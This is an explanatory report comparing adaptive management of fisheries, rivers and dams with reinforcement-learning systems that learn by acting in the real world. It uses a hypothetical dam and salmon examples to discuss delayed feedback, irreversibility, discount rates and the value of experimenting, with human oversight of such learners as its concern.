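# Overseeing AI that learns by intervening in slow, noisy real-world systems

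## Background: managing by experiment, in rivers and in machines

Adaptive management is a way to manage a fishery, river or wildlife population when it is hard to predict how it will respond. Managers treat their decisions as tests of stated hypotheses, monitor the results and use them to adjust later decisions. Ecologists developed the method in the 1970s, and agencies have since tried it on salmon runs, duck hunting, hydropower dams and coral reefs.

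Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence closest to managing by experiment. A program acts, observes what follows, receives a numerical score and adjusts its behavior to score higher. Its best-known successes came in games and simulators, where a program can fail and restart a million times. Engineers now also let such programs act on patients, students, shoppers and buildings, where failures have consequences and the outcome that matters may arrive months or years later. In this report, a *learner* is an AI system that changes its behavior in response to the results of its own actions in the world. People who oversee a learner in a slow, noisy setting face problems that fishery and river managers have been writing about for fifty years.

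### Origins in fisheries and forests

By the 1950s, fishery and wildlife agencies had a settled way of handling what they didn't know about an ecosystem. They would fund research on its parts, harvest cautiously until the results came in, and then work out the best policy. Walters (1986), in *Adaptive Management of Renewable Resources*, criticizes this plan on two grounds. First, someone eventually has to combine the findings about the parts, small errors compound in the process, and there is always some part that nobody can study. Second, when managers hold a stock steady out of caution, they get no evidence of how it would behave at any other level.

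Carl Walters, a fisheries scientist at the University of British Columbia, had come to this view through modeling. In the late 1960s he and the ecologist C. S. Holling began running short workshops in which scientists, managers and policy staff built a computer model of their problem together. The models predicted poorly but were very good for showing what people didn't know. In workshops on subjects from Canadian forest insects to a ski village in the Austrian Alps, participants kept finding that hardly anyone had studied some process they all agreed was important, because its effects showed only over large areas or many years. One example was how the number of young fish depends on the number of parents.

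The approach's founding text is Holling's *Adaptive Environmental Assessment and Management* (1978). Much of the work behind it took place at the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), near Vienna. IIASA's summary for executives, *Expect the Unexpected* (1979), counted about thirty trials since 1974. It describes a year of workshops alternating with periods of research, a model that participants revise each time, and monitoring that continues after the policy takes effect. The summary emphasizes flexibility and bringing opponents together.

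Walters and Hilborn (1975), in *Adaptive Control of Fishing Systems*, took the idea of deliberate experiment from engineering, where the theory of "adaptive" or "dual" control deals with steering a machine while still learning how it responds. Walters traces the word "dual" to the Soviet mathematician Feldbaum, who noted that a control action can both move the system and change what the controller knows. The two effects often conflict, because the disturbances that reveal the most about a system tend to reduce its output.

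### The cycle, with one salmon run as the example

The cycle consists of setting objectives, building rival models, acting, monitoring and updating. Walters and Hilborn worked on the sockeye salmon of the Fraser River in British Columbia, a case that illustrates each step.

They aimed to maximize the sum of all future catches, with each catch discounted by the number of years until it arrives. The discount rate affects how much is worth sacrificing now in order to learn. At a rate of zero, better information would improve catches over an endless future and so would justify any sacrifice in the present.

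Next come the rival models. Fraser sockeye return as adults about four years after their parents spawn, and over the range in the records, which ran from 1939 to 1973, more spawners had simply meant more returns. Any number of curves fit such data. Walters draws two and, in an exercise for students, puts numbers on them. With S for spawners and R for returning adults, both in millions:

- dome-shaped curve: R = S × exp(1.96 − 0.44 S + w)
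- leveling curve: R = S × exp(w) / (0.1237 + 0.1025 S)

Here w is the luck of the year, a random number with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3. At one million spawners and average luck, the curves give returns of 4.6 and 4.4 million, too close to tell apart. At three million spawners, they give 5.7 and 7.0 million. Comparing rival curves is useful because they lead to different decisions. The largest sustainable catch comes at about 1.6 million spawners on the dome-shaped curve and 2.2 million on the other.

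Biological research alone often cannot settle the question. Sainsbury (1991), in *Application of an experimental approach to management of a tropical multispecies fishery*, argues that in fisheries with many species, research on the underlying processes may not distinguish between the candidate models at reasonable cost or in time to be useful. The remaining evidence has to come from managing the fishery. Managers let a chosen number of fish through to spawn (action) and count the adults that come back (monitoring).

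Managers then update the probability of each model by Bayes' rule. The new probability is proportional to the old one multiplied by the probability of the observed result under that model. Suppose managers start with even odds on the two curves, let one million fish spawn, and four years later see a return exactly on the leveling curve. The probability of that curve rises from 50 percent to 50.2 percent. With three million spawners, an equally perfect fit after the same four years raises it to 56 percent.

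### Active and passive learning

Those two numbers account for most of the difference between passive and active learning. A passive learner takes whatever action is best on present knowledge and learns only as a by-product. An active learner chooses actions partly for what they will reveal. A *probe* is an action taken at least partly to find out how the system responds. In *Adaptive management where are we now*, Rist, Campbell and Frost describe active management as treating the options as hypotheses and experimenting on them, and passive management as carrying out one preferred plan and modifying it as experience grows.

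Managers who use the passive form can stop learning without anyone noticing. Walters and Hilborn warn that a fishery that follows the best-fitting curve may settle at a level that is not the true optimum and does not produce the data that would reveal it. Meanwhile, the old records from more turbulent years become outdated as the river and the fish change.

Williams (2011), in *Passive and active adaptive management*, calls the distinction between the two "somewhat ambiguous", and a case in Walters shows why. Around 1980, an analysis of a declining sockeye stock estimated that the best number of spawners was several times the existing number. This was only a best estimate, and nobody had calculated the value of learning from the change. But following the recommendation meant going outside the range of recent experience, as an experimenter would have done. After much argument, the managers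 agreed to rebuild the run, partly under the label of an experiment.

Walters argues that a passive policy, followed mechanically, would often produce its own experiments, because estimates from sparse data vary widely and the actions based on them would vary too. But people do not follow the policy mechanically. He describes meetings where a new estimate was far from the old one, and those present rechecked the arithmetic in the hope of finding an error, found none, and discarded the new estimate anyway. An AI learner has no such reluctance unless its designers build it in. Its absence removes an obstacle to learning but also a safeguard, since Walters himself thinks people are right to be suspicious of new data and old models.

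In this theory, he also values learning only so far as it improves later decisions. A manager who experiments merely out of curiosity is therefore giving up fish that belong to other people without a benefit that the theory counts.

### Reinforcement learning

*Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (Gazi, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that interact with people, sets out the standard vocabulary. At each decision time the learner observes the *state*, the variables that describe the current situation. It takes an *action*, receives a *reward*, and the world moves to a new state. The *policy* is the learner's rule for picking an action in each state. HeartSteps, for example, is a phone program that encourages people to walk. The state includes where the user is and whether they are already active, the action is to send a walking suggestion or not, and the reward in one recent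 design is the user's commitment that day to being active.

The learner's aim is the policy with the largest expected total reward, usually with later rewards discounted:

R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …, with γ between 0 and 1.

This is the fishery's discounted catch under another name. The choice of γ sets the learner's planning horizon, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps. With yearly decisions and γ = 0.9, a benefit that arrives four years later keeps 66 percent of its weight. With γ = 0.5 it keeps 6 percent, so a sacrifice made today for more fish in four years will mostly count as a loss. Gazi and colleagues note that designers often choose a smaller γ because it makes learning from scarce data more stable.

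The learner does not know in advance how the world responds, so it has to divide its actions between *exploitation*, doing what has looked best so far, and *exploration*, trying something less certain to see what happens. The simplest method picks an action at random a small fraction of the time. Exploration is probing, though a random choice is a much cruder probe than one a statistician has planned.

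A *model-based* learner estimates how states and rewards follow from actions, then plans with that model. A *model-free* learner does not build such a model, and it can reach an excellent policy without being able to predict the next state. Q-learning, the classic example, keeps a running estimate of the total future reward for each action in each state. After every step, it shifts the estimate for the action just taken a little toward the reward received plus the discounted value of the best next action.

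### The two side by side

Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*, find that both fields address the same problem, with states, actions, rewards, and an unknown response that the decision-maker discovers by acting. The fields differ in what they mean by learning. In the theory of adaptive management, learning means shifting probability among explicit models, as in the salmon calculation above, so anyone can see afterward which hypothesis gained probability. Model-free reinforcement learning changes the policy instead, which Chapman and colleagues compare to an experienced manager lowering the duck quota after a bad year without writing an equation.

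The case for the model-free route is that the explicit route leaves out so much. On the Tallapoosa River in the southeastern United States, managers spent about a decade adjusting flows from a hydropower dam for the sake of fish, boaters and power revenue. Their formal decision problem reduced this to three states of the river and four flow schedules, because the mathematics could not handle more. A proposed plan for horseshoe crab harvests in Delaware Bay, where migrating shorebirds called red knots had declined steeply, considered just two competing models of the birds. Bayes' rule only divides probability among the models on the list, so more data cannot correct for the absence of the true one.

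But model-free methods need a lot of experience. Chapman and colleagues describe hundreds of thousands of repeated episodes, which only a simulator can supply. Gazi and colleagues observe that in the field's great successes, the learner could interact at length with the target system or a faithful simulator, and the system did not change much afterward. The program that beat champion players of the racing game Gran Turismo trained entirely in simulation, and its makers then froze the policy. A river has only one spring a year and changes while people are studying it. A river learner would therefore have to train on a simulated river, and building the simulator brings back many of the assumptions that model-free methods were meant to avoid. Chapman and colleagues report that policies trained in a single environment often fail after small departures from it, and they recommend training across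 many varied simulations and checking against historical records.

They also compare active learning to a learner's training phase, and passive learning to its evaluation phase, when it acts on what it has learned. The comparison is inexact on one point that matters to an overseer, since a passive manager keeps updating with every year's data, while a learner in evaluation, as they describe it, no longer changes its policy.

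For a decision made once a year among a handful of options, an explicit list of models seems better than a model-free policy. The list may be too short, but an overseer can inspect it, dispute it and add to it. A model-free policy gives the overseer less to question, and Chapman and colleagues ask whether anyone would be at fault for a bad outcome from trial and error. The case for a model-free policy is stronger where there are many sensors, frequent decisions and a good simulator.

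### Late results, lasting damage, reluctant institutions

Three difficulties recur in both fields, and the first is *delay*, the time between an action and the outcome by which it should be judged. Chapman and colleagues list it among the main challenges in all three field cases they review. By the time the outcome appears, the decision-maker has acted several more times and the weather has varied, so it is no longer obvious which action caused the outcome.

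Some actions are also *irreversible* in practice, meaning that nobody can restore the earlier state of the world soon enough to be useful or without unacceptable expense or disruption. A program playing a video game avoids this problem because it can restart the game. Engineers in South Carolina diverted the Santee River into Charleston Harbor, expecting among other things that the flow would flush out silt. According to IIASA, the diversion instead created a stagnant pool of salt water under the surface that trapped the silt and raised dredging costs. By then the scheme was generating electricity, and returning the river to its course had become politically impractical. An action can therefore become irreversible because people depend on it, even if it is physically possible to undo.

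Finally, institutions resist probing. On the Fraser, Walters and Hilborn proposed letting more salmon spawn to see what would happen. As Walters tells it, some biologists objected that fishermen would lose catch and stop trusting the managers, and that more basic research could settle the matter without disturbing anything. Government biologists then offered a smaller test on one or a few spawning sites. In *Challenges in adaptive management of riparian and coastal ecosystems*, Walters (1997) explains that he and Hilborn thought this test would mislead because it could not show whether a larger run would recolonize abandoned spawning grounds. Pink salmon in the same river had done so. A few thousand appeared in one upriver tributary in the early 1950s, decades after a landslide had cut the species off, and by the late 1980s several million were returning to the upper river. The objections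 were reasonable, since the lost catch was certain and the gain was not. Such arguments usually won, and most of the planning exercises Walters joined never led to a large field experiment.

### Where machines learn by acting now

According to Gazi and colleagues, the most mature use is the adaptive experiment, in which an algorithm assigns students or patients to treatments and raises the odds of assigning those that have worked so far. Recommendation systems, online marketplaces and tutoring programs that adjust the difficulty of questions also learn from their users. Health coaching is a newer use. One coaching system, HeartSteps, has been deployed four times, and a fifth deployment is in preparation. The use of AI in cooling equipment goes back further. Google DeepMind reported in 2016 that its AI had cut the cooling bill of Google's data centers by 40 percent.

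Language models now learn by intervening too. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, describe agents that write code, run it and learn from what happens, and agents that operate a computer through the same screen and keyboard as a person. They expect agents to design and conduct their own laboratory experiments in materials science and medicine. The delay before a result ranges from seconds for a piece of code to half a year or more for a patient's heart.

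David Silver, who led the work on the Go program AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, want much more of this. They argue that imitating people can bring a system up to human competence at many tasks, but that the texts that still improve a strong model are running out and don't contain discoveries nobody has made. Human ratings are also limiting, because if an expert scores a proposed action without seeing its results, the system can never benefit from a strategy that the expert undervalues. Silver and Sutton would therefore base rewards on consequences, such as exam results for a tutor, sleep and resting heart rate for a health assistant, and measured carbon dioxide for an agent meant to slow global warming. These agents would learn continuously over months or years, and users' feedback would adjust which signals count.

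Their leading example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs by human mathematicians and generated a hundred million more by interacting with a proof checker. It is strong evidence for learning from experience when feedback is immediate and free of noise, and failed attempts do no harm. With carbon dioxide, feedback is slow and noisy, and a failed intervention can do damage. The step from proofs to carbon dioxide is the weakest in their argument.

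Silver and Sutton concede that people have fewer opportunities to intervene when agents pursue long-term goals on their own, but they also see safety benefits. An agent that keeps learning can adapt when equipment fails or people show distress, and users can gradually correct a badly chosen reward. Learning from the physical world also takes time, which they say may act as a "natural brake" on how fast AI improves itself. However, correction works only if harm becomes visible while it is still small and reparable, which is not the case when effects are long delayed or an action is irreversible. Slow feedback also delays an agent's learning without slowing its actions. A learner in charge of the Fraser fishery would set four years of catches before it saw the result of the first.

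### A dam, a fish and a learner

A hypothetical hydropower dam stands on a river with a native fish. Each spring, while the fish spawn, a learner chooses between a normal release of water and a high one. A high release costs 5 million dollars in lost power. It may help the young fish survive, or it may do nothing. The outcome is the number of adults that return from that spring's spawning, which nobody knows until four years later.

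| Adaptive management | Reinforcement learning | At the dam |
|---|---|---|
| Condition of the system | State | Fish counts so far, water in the reservoir |
| Management action | Action | Normal or high release |
| Objective | Reward | Value of returning fish, less the cost of lost power |
| Decision rule | Policy | When to make a high release |
| Probe | Exploration | A high release made partly to see what it does |

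A simple model of the fish is

ln N = a + b x + e

where N is the number of adults returning from one spring's spawning, x is 1 after a high release and 0 after a normal one, and e is the luck of the year, with mean zero and standard deviation 0.5. The learner does not know b, the effect of the high release. On this scale a standard deviation of 0.5 means multiplying or dividing by about 1.65. If 10,000 adults is typical after a normal release, about two years in three will bring between 6,100 and 16,500, and one year in twenty will fall outside the range from 3,750 to 26,600, all without any change in the water. That is noisier than the 0.3 in the sockeye exercise, though the delay is the same.

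The reward also depends on the dollar value of a returning adult. Data can't determine that value, so the dam's owner or its regulator has to choose it. The count from the first spring comes in during the fifth year, after the learner has set the releases for the second, third and fourth springs without any results. If all four springs had high releases, they will have cost 20 million dollars before the first count comes in.

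## Deciding whether to learn in the field at all

### How often the experiments took place

By 1997, Walters had helped plan adaptive management for rivers and coasts in 25 exercises over about twenty years. Seven led to large field experiments, and he thought only two of those had adequate controls and replication. In two other exercises, nobody could find a practical experiment to run. The rest either produced nothing visible or became modeling projects with no clear end.

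*Is Adaptive Management Helping to Solve Fisheries Problems?* (Walters, 2007) counted more than 100 attempts at adaptive management. Most failed without ever starting an experiment, and the few experiments that began had serious monitoring problems.

Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, found 1,336 journal articles on adaptive management in ecology, fisheries, forestry and conservation. Only 61 were presented as accounts of putting it into practice, and they described 54 projects. Half of the projects had quantitative results, and 13 compared the results with a stated model of the system. Most of the 13 had run for ten years or less. The longest, the regulation of duck hunting in the United States, had run for 25 years.

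All three counts measure how often managers carried out an experiment, not whether the fish or birds benefited. The counts may also be too low, because agencies sometimes experiment without publishing, and Westgate and colleagues found another 58 articles about projects that were just starting.

Most of these efforts ended before anyone changed a harvest or a water release. A learner is unlikely to fail that way, because it starts acting as soon as someone switches it on. The few experiments that went ahead with poor monitoring are a more relevant warning. Johnson and Pine, in *Governing for Learning*, describe restoration programs that agencies label adaptive although nobody has written down alternative hypotheses or decided what result would change the plan. Years later such a program "has data but no learning". A learner could easily produce the same result, a long log of actions and rewards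 from which no one can tell what caused what.

In *Deconstructing Adaptive Management*, Gregory, Ohlson and Arvai (2006) suspect that adaptive management's failures are due less to the method than to choosing problems for it indiscriminately. If they are right, an overseer can avoid many failures by screening problems before a learner intervenes.

### Seven questions to answer first

Johnson and Pine want agencies to answer seven questions in writing before they call a program adaptive management. Staff with training in decision science would review the answers, and a senior manager would sign them. If any answer is "no," the agency would have to choose another way to decide. The questions come from a US Department of the Interior guide, whose *Problem-Scoping Key for Adaptive Management* has a similar rule. The table applies the questions to the dam and to a phone program that, like HeartSteps,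 prompts people to walk.

| Question | Dam | Walking prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Does the decision-maker have the legal authority? | Only if the operating license lets the owner vary spring releases | Yes, for users who have agreed to take part |
| Does the decision recur? | Once a year | Up to several times a day, for many users |
| Can the parties settle on measurable objectives? | Only if they can agree on what a returning fish is worth | Perhaps: users want health and few interruptions, while a company may want them to keep opening the app |
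| Can someone list the possible actions? | Yes: normal or high release | Yes: send a prompt or don't |
| Are there plausible rival models? | Yes: high releases help young fish, or do nothing | Yes: prompts get people walking, or wear out their patience |
| Can monitoring compare predictions with results? | Slowly: noisy counts, four years late | For steps, within minutes; for heart disease, only after years |
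| Can later decisions change? | Only if power contracts leave the water free | Yes, through a software update |

The dam offers fewer chances to use what is learned than it seems to. Under a ten-year permit the owner makes ten decisions, but only the counts from the first six springs arrive in time to affect a later release. Gregory and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which dam operators try several flows to help salmon. Testing three or four flow levels for up to four years each takes 12 to 16 years, and repeating the test doubles that. The phone program has far more decisions to learn from, but only a limited number with any one person. Gazi and colleagues point out that users may delete a badly timed program, and that the next group of users, with newer phones, may respond differently from the last.

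The question about objectives is stricter for a learner than for an agency, because a learner needs a numerical objective from the start. US duck managers have updated rival population models every year since 1995, at first to maximize the sustainable harvest. Johnson and Pine report that the managers came to see that harvest was a poor stand-in for what people valued, which was taking part in hunting and enjoying it. The managers then reconsidered their objectives, models and regulations. A reward for harvest would have given a learner no reason to question that objective, so someone else has to be responsible for asking whether the reward still makes sense.

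A model-free learner fails the fifth question, taken literally, because it has no rival models. The *Problem-Scoping Key* states that adaptive management cannot proceed without a model's predictions. An overseer can get around this by keeping a few simple models alongside the learner and recording what each predicts before every action. At the dam, that means recording two numbers a year. The learner doesn't need these predictions, but without them nobody can tell whether a good count is evidence for high releases or the result of a lucky year.

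The *Problem-Scoping Key* also asks whether uncertainty about an action's effects makes the decision difficult. If the law requires a high release every spring, or the owner could never afford one, learning how the fish respond will not change the release, so there is no reason to experiment.

Requiring a yes to all seven questions may be too strict. Gregory and colleagues note that some of the problems where managers most need help with uncertainty are "undeniably large and complex and messy", and a strict screen would exclude many of them. They suggest testing part of such a problem, such as one tributary, provided the findings will scale up. For an AI that learns in the field, though, I would put the burden of proof on whoever wants to proceed despite a "no". Without learning in the field, the owner can still use an AI policy that no longer updates itself, or a simple rule.

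### Simulation and old records

Even if the answer to all seven questions is yes, a field experiment makes little sense when simulation or existing records could settle the matter more cheaply. Many agencies have hoped they could. In seven of Walters's cases, the planning exercise gave way to years of data gathering and increasingly detailed simulation. At one workshop, an agency representative called the models under discussion "toy models" that "real models" would eventually replace.

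Walters thinks this hope is mistaken, mainly because of the limits on what historical data can test. Rival models, like the two sockeye curves, can fit the past equally well and still make very different predictions about a new policy. This also happens when possible causes have changed together. Off British Columbia, for example, the survival of hatchery salmon at sea fell from the mid-1970s onward, while hatcheries were releasing more fish and ocean temperatures and currents were shifting. Reasonable models based on either crowding or ocean changes can match this record. If crowding was the cause, releasing still more fish could be useless and could harm wild salmon, but if the ocean was the cause, the hatcheries were not at fault.

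The dam can have the same problem. Suppose its owner has twenty years of records but made high releases in every wet spring and no dry ones. In model A, a high release adds 0.4 to ln N and rain has no effect. In model B, rain adds 0.4 and the release has no effect. The two models make identical predictions for every spring on record, so under Bayes' rule the records don't change their odds, and neither would another twenty years of the same practice. But for a high release in a dry spring, model A predicts 49 percent more adults and model B predicts no gain.

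Adding detail to the models doesn't solve this. Each extra process brings parameters that the data support less well. Walters notes that errors also compound, because the number of young fish per adult comes from multiplying survival rates at successive life stages.

Existing records can sometimes show which suspected cause is responsible, if the causes changed at different times. After engineers built Libby Dam on the Kootenai River, the endangered white sturgeon downstream stopped producing enough young. Walters and his colleague Josh Korman tested three explanations in a model. Loss of backwater habitat should have caused the failure many years before it happened, and loss of nutrients several years after. Only the reduction in summer flows fit the timing. This result could save managers from paying for fertilizer or new backwaters that would not bring the sturgeon back, which is a good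 reason to search existing records before experimenting on a river.

Researchers in reinforcement learning have two replies to Walters. The first, advised by Chapman and colleagues, is to train across many simulations so that the policy performs tolerably whichever one is closest to the real system. If half the simulated rivers follow model A and half follow model B, a learner will estimate that a high release in a dry spring yields about 25 percent more fish, which is a sensible hedge but wrong for both kinds of river. The second is to give the learner a memory of past counts. It could then discover in simulation that it is worth trying one high release in a dry spring and seeing how many fish return, but it would still have to run that trial on the real river.

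The other reply is *offline* reinforcement learning, in which a learner works out a policy from records of past situations, actions and results, without trying anything new. Chapman and colleagues acknowledge that such records show outcomes only for the actions people took. The dam's archive, for example, contains no high release in a dry spring. Statisticians have methods for estimating how an untried policy would have performed, and Chapman and colleagues cite a policy for treating sepsis, learned from hospital records, with an estimated reduction in deaths of 1.8 to 3.7 percent. No one treated patients by the policy to obtain that figure.

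### How well such policies transfer

Some learned policies have worked in real systems. Chapman and colleagues describe a learner, trained on simulated winds, that steered a balloon through the stratosphere over the Pacific for 39 days. Much of the other evidence comes from cooling. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by a team from DeepMind, Google and the equipment maker Trane, reports energy savings of about 9 and 13 percent in live tests at two sites, and lists learning from offline data among the difficulties. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) cites savings of 14 to 21 percent from an offline policy in a working data center. *Offline Reinforcement-Learning-Based Power Control for Application-Agnostic Energy Efficiency* (2026) describes a controller that learned from logs to manage a processor's power. It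 substantially cut energy use on a live machine, with a tolerable loss of speed.

These are real successes on working equipment. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that at the two sites with Trane, the learner had to beat controllers that engineers had tuned during a recent refit. But the tests lasted only about three months, in the mild season between heating and full cooling, so they are weak evidence of how the learner would perform in a heat wave or in its third year. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026), a review, notes that the performance of learned controllers has declined in the field as conditions changed, and that simplified assumptions about a building's occupancy or load have made simulated results look too good. A chiller also responds quickly and has many sensors, so operators will usually know the same day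 if a policy transfers badly, whereas at the dam they would have to wait four years.

So far, the evidence from fisheries research comes only from simulation. In *Using machine learning to inform harvest control rule design*, Montealegre-Mora, Boettiger, Walters and colleagues (2024) trained a learner to set yearly harvests of walleye, a freshwater sport fish, in Alberta. Their simulated lake tracks fish in 20 age classes, and in one year out of forty, on average, it produces 10 to 30 times the usual number of young. The learner practiced for six million simulated years, which took under two hours.

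When the goal was total catch, the learned policies did no better than simple rules. They scored about 250, while a rule with three adjustable numbers, tuned on the same simulator, scored 253, and taking a fixed share of the fish every year scored 237. These differences are small, since scores varied by about 25 between runs. When only large, old fish counted, a learner that saw both the total weight of the stock and the average weight of a fish scored 127, about 30 percent above the best alternative. It had learned to wait for years after a huge crop of young fish, then fish heavily once they were big.

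Montealegre-Mora and colleagues trained and tested their policies on the same simulated lake, so the gain may not carry over to a real one. The result for total catch may be more useful to an overseer. If very different rules bring in nearly the same catch across all the plausible simulators, there is little point in running a field experiment to find the best rule. Simulation can thus help people identify questions that aren't worth taking to the field and find strategies nobody had considered, but the dam's owner can't learn from it whether the river follows model A or model B.

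### When nobody can list the possibilities

People who study these methods disagree about what to do when nobody can write down the rival explanations. Johnson and Pine hold that adaptive management suits uncertainty that more evidence can reduce, but not "deep" uncertainty, where "we don't know what we don't know". They would use other forms of participatory decision-making there. One reason, according to Gregory and colleagues, is that people who know very little about a system may be unable to state a testable hypothesis or to separate the effect of their experiment from everything else going on, which would make the results impossible to interpret.

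Chapman and colleagues take nearly the opposite view. They think the benefits of an adaptive approach are clearest under deep uncertainty about how a system works, and that reinforcement learning may be most promising there. They object that the standard method requires managers to list the uncertainties and assign probabilities to them. Few can do this for an ecosystem that might cross a tipping point or is changing with the climate. Even the duck program is running into trouble, because its population models leave out climate change. A model-free learner doesn't require such a list, and Chapman and colleagues cite work in which learners showed promise of handling unknown tipping points better than fixed rules of thumb.

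Part of the disagreement is over what the word means. Johnson and Pine use it for possibilities that nobody has thought of. Chapman and colleagues also use it for cases where people can name the possibilities but can't tell from the data which is true, or can't compute with so many. Johnson and Pine don't give up easily on such cases either. Below Glen Canyon Dam on the Colorado River, where falling reservoir levels threaten to let in smallmouth bass, managers are very unsure how bad the invasion would be or what would stop it. Johnson and Pine still advise them to write down competing hypotheses and decide in advance how the results will change what they do.

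A real difference remains over possibilities that nobody has imagined, and it depends on where the learner gets its experience. People write the simulators, so a process that nobody has thought of will be missing from all of them. Logged data contain only the effects that past actions happened to produce. Direct experience of the real system can include effects nobody anticipated, and there a model-free learner has an advantage because it can respond to an effect without anyone having a theory of it. This advantage is valuable when trials are plentiful and mistakes do little harm. Chapman and colleagues concede that changing systems remain hard for learners, and that problems of safety and explanation grow worse in the systems people understand least.

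Johnson and Pine's argument is the stronger one for slow systems where harm lasts. Suppose that high releases at the dam spread a parasite nobody has thought of. A manager with two models would eventually see counts lower than either predicts, a sign that the list of models is incomplete. A model-free learner would drift back toward normal releases without diagnosing the problem. Either way, the first bad count would come only after four springs of releases, when the parasite might already be permanently established, and the river is so noisy that the count would be easy to dismiss.

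## Deciding how much to probe

A high release at the dam changes the river and, four years later, produces a fish count that is evidence about whether high releases help the fish. A normal release also changes the river, but its count adds nothing on that question if the owner already knows what count to expect after a normal spring. Feldbaum's theory of dual control deals with choosing actions both for their effect on the system and for the information they produce. An overseer can use it to work out how much power, catch or money to give up for that information.

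### How a learner gets stuck

Suppose permanent high releases either help, adding 0.4 to ln N (about 49 percent more adults), or do nothing. If they help, the extra fish are worth 12 million dollars a year, a net gain of 7 million after the 5 million in lost power. If they do nothing, the owner loses 5 million a year. The owner puts the probability that they help at 40 percent.

In odds form, Bayes' rule multiplies the odds that high releases help by a ratio. The ratio is the probability of the observed count under the "helps" model divided by its probability under the "does nothing" model. If the count of adults after a high release exactly matches the "helps" model's prediction, the ratio is exp(0.4² / (2 × 0.5²)), or 1.38, and the probability that high releases help rises from 40 to 48 percent. A count that exactly matches the "does nothing" model's prediction lowers the probability to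 33 percent. After a normal release, both models predict the same count, so the ratio is 1 and the probability stays at 40 percent whatever the count.

A passive learner compares the options using what it already knows. High releases are worth 0.4 × 7 − 0.6 × 5 = −0.2 million dollars a year and normal releases are worth zero, so it makes a normal release. The count that follows has no bearing on whether high releases work, so the comparison comes out the same the next spring. After a century the learner would still put the probability that they work at 40 percent, even on a river where they would have earned 7 million dollars every year. The break-even probability is 5/12, or about 42 percent. A learner that started at 43 percent would have begun with high releases and had its first evidence four years later.

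A dual controller avoids this trap because it treats the probabilities themselves as part of the state. Pascal, Akian and colleagues, in *A Universal 2-state n-action Adaptive Management Solver*, set up adaptive management in this way. In simplified form, the value of being in state x with probabilities b over the models is

V(x, b) = max over actions a of { r(x, b, a) + γ E[V(x′, b′)] }

where r is the reward expected at once, and x′ and b′ are the state and the probabilities one step later. The action steers the system through x′ and reveals it through b′. A passive learner also updates b when a count comes in, but it plans as if b will never change, so a probe looks to it like pure loss.

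Managers of threatened species have too few observations for the exploration that ordinary reinforcement learning needs, so Pascal and colleagues work out the whole policy, including the response to each possible result, before anyone acts. This policy is hard to compute, so in practice people use approximations. It also depends on the list of models, which experts usually supply.

To avoid relying on experts, Pascal and colleagues start from the policies. If a population is either low or high and there are two possible actions, only four policies exist, because either action can be chosen in each state. Four models are then enough, each representing all the systems in which a given policy is best. With n actions, the number is n². The method is limited to two states and assumes that the system's dynamics stay the same, but the idea is useful at any dam or clinic. A manager has no reason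 to spend resources distinguishing two models for which the same policy is best, even if their differences may interest a biologist.

### What an answer is worth

The *expected value of perfect information* is the most that anyone should pay to know which model is true. It compares the average result of choosing after the truth comes out with the result of the best choice now:

EVPI = Σₘ p(m) maxₐ V(a, m) − maxₐ Σₘ p(m) V(a, m)

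Here p(m) is the probability of model m, and V(a, m) is the value of action a if m is true. At the dam, an owner who knew the truth would adopt high releases in the 40 percent of cases where they help and leave the river alone otherwise. That is worth 0.4 × 7 + 0.6 × 0 = 2.8 million dollars a year. Without the information, the best choice is no change, which is worth zero, so perfect information is worth 2.8 million dollars a year.

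The value is highest when the decision is close. It would be 2.9 million for an owner whose estimate is exactly the break-even probability, but 0.7 million for one who sees only a 10 percent chance that high releases help.

Suppose the owner alternates high and normal releases for eight years. The count from the eighth spring arrives in year 12, so the answer can guide releases from year 13 onward. Assume for now that the trial settles the matter completely and that its four high releases bring no benefit themselves. The information is then worth 2.8 million a year from year 13, forever, and it costs 5 million in each of years 1, 3, 5 and 7. The present value of a sum in year t is that sum divided by (1 + r)ᵗ, where r is the discount rate.

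| Discount rate | Value of the information (million dollars) | Cost of the high releases (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 65.5 | 17.8 |
| 7% | 17.8 | 15.4 |
| 10% | 8.9 | 14.0 |

The trial is well worth its cost at a discount rate of 3 percent, barely pays for itself at 7 percent and loses money at 10 percent. A public agency that discounts at 3 percent and a company that discounts at 10 percent could agree on everything about the river and still make opposite decisions about the trial.

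The designer of a learner makes this choice by setting γ, which equals 1/(1 + r). A value of 0.9 per year discounts the future more heavily than it seems to. It corresponds to a discount rate of 11 percent, and a dual controller with that setting would not run the trial. If the designer picked 0.9 to make training more stable, nobody may have noticed that this also determined whether to experiment on the river.

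The middle column of the table is an upper bound, because real experiments do not give perfect information. Suppose the trial would detect a real benefit 80 percent of the time and would report a benefit 10 percent of the time when there is none. The owner who acts on the result can expect 0.4 × 0.8 × 7 − 0.6 × 0.1 × 5 = 1.94 million a year instead of 2.8 million. At 7 percent the information is then worth 12.3 million, less than the trial costs. The number of springs needed to reach a given error rate depends on the trial's design.

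The cost column is probably also too high. It assumes that an occasional high release does nothing for the fish, which might be true if they need many good springs in a row. If each release instead helped as much as it would under a permanent policy, its expected cost would be the 0.2 million from the passive learner's calculation, and the trial would be worth running at all three rates. An overseer should therefore find out early whether a single high release helps the fish at all, since this affects the result more than the choice between 3 and 7 percent.

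The calculation also assumes that the owner will operate long enough to use the result. Under a ten-year permit, this trial ends too late to change any releases. Under a thirty-year permit, the information is worth 27 million at a 3 percent discount rate but only 12.5 million at 7 percent, which doesn't cover the cost. These figures exclude the separate value of waiting before taking an irreversible action.

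### When the probe costs more than the answer

Managers of Pacific halibut faced this problem. The number of young fish joining the stock rose and fell over decades, and scientists could explain this either by crowding among the adults or by slow changes in the ocean. The two explanations called for different harvests. To tell them apart, managers would have had to push the stock well away from its usual size, regardless of ocean conditions, and the losses from that experiment would have outweighed its benefits.

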